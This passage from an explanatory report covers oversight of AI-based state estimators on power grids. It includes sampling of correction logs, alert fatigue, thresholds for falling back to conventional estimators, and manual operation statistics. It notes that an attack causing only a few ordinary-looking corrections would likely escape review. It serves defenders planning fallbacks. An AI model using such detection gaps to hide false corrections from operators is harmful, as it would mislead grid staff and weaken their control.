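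These replies reduce the overload, but the operator would never see an attack that causes only a few ordinary-looking corrections. Someone with more time could review a sample of the log later, but this works better for persistent problems than for brief ones. If 1% of corrections are suspicious, an analyst who checks 20 random entries a day has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one within 30 days. If only one in 10,000 is suspicious, the chance is about 6%. The analyst would do better to start with corrections that were large, involved secure meters, or affected a decision.

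Operators may also learn to ignore the flags on their screens if a tenth of the values always carry one. Neither NERC's standard nor the joint guidance limits how many flags a display can show, so companies would have to test their displays with their own staff. Even so, having flags is better than having none, and Moshtagh and colleagues left flags for operators to future work in the version of the learned estimator they tested.

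### Returning to simpler methods

Operators also need a way to stop using a correction step they no longer trust. The joint guidance recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when an AI system's outputs fall below the company's performance or safety limits. It also advises companies to include instructions for bypassing an AI system in their incident plans, and to negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features in equipment they buy. The industry already plans for lost data. FERC and ERO's *Real time Assessments* (2021), a presentation on how companies analyse the grid, includes the loss of real-time data and alternative analysis tools.

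The obvious fallback for a learned estimator is a conventional one that runs alongside it on the original readings. A company might switch to the conventional estimate if the two estimates differ by more than 1 degree at any bus for five minutes, or if software has replaced more than 30% of the readings. These thresholds are examples, and engineers would have to choose their own after measuring how often normal operation exceeds them.

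On the grid that Moshtagh and colleagues studied, falling back to a conventional estimator would require SCADA data as well as PMU readings. The fallback also needs the original, uncorrected readings. If the archive holds only corrected values, the conventional estimator has to use the output of the software that the operator has just decided not to trust.

Returning to older software doesn't remove false readings. Least-squares estimation doesn't filter out an error that all the meters share, and a neural network trained on past values might even be slightly more accurate in that case. A disagreement between the two estimates is therefore a reason to check the meters, but it doesn't show which estimate is right.

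If no software is trustworthy, staff can run some equipment by hand, using local gauges. In a survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Another 34% said they could partly do so, and 40% did not know. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report with recommendations for US policymakers, cites the 15% figure to argue that AI security policy should give more weight to keeping services running during disruptions.

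Many respondents did not know, so the figure doesn't mean that the other 85% would fail. The figure is also self-reported and covers many industries, and a large grid with hundreds of substations may be harder to run by hand than a single factory. But the uncertainty is a concern. Every security chief who answered a smaller companion survey expected operations to continue through a complete compromise of the company's IT systems, and 62% were counting on temporary manual control. Yet the plant managers and front-line staff who would provide that control must take part in only 58% of the exercises the chiefs described.

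Automation may weaken this fallback further. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to work without it, and they recommend clear operating procedures and training that keeps manual skills in use. Of the practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

Two days of manual operation would give technicians time to check the most important meters, but it may not be enough to find out what happened. CERT Polska's investigation of the second heat and power plant took more than three months. A company would probably have to return to automatic control well before it had an explanation, using a conventional estimator and whichever meters its technicians had verified.
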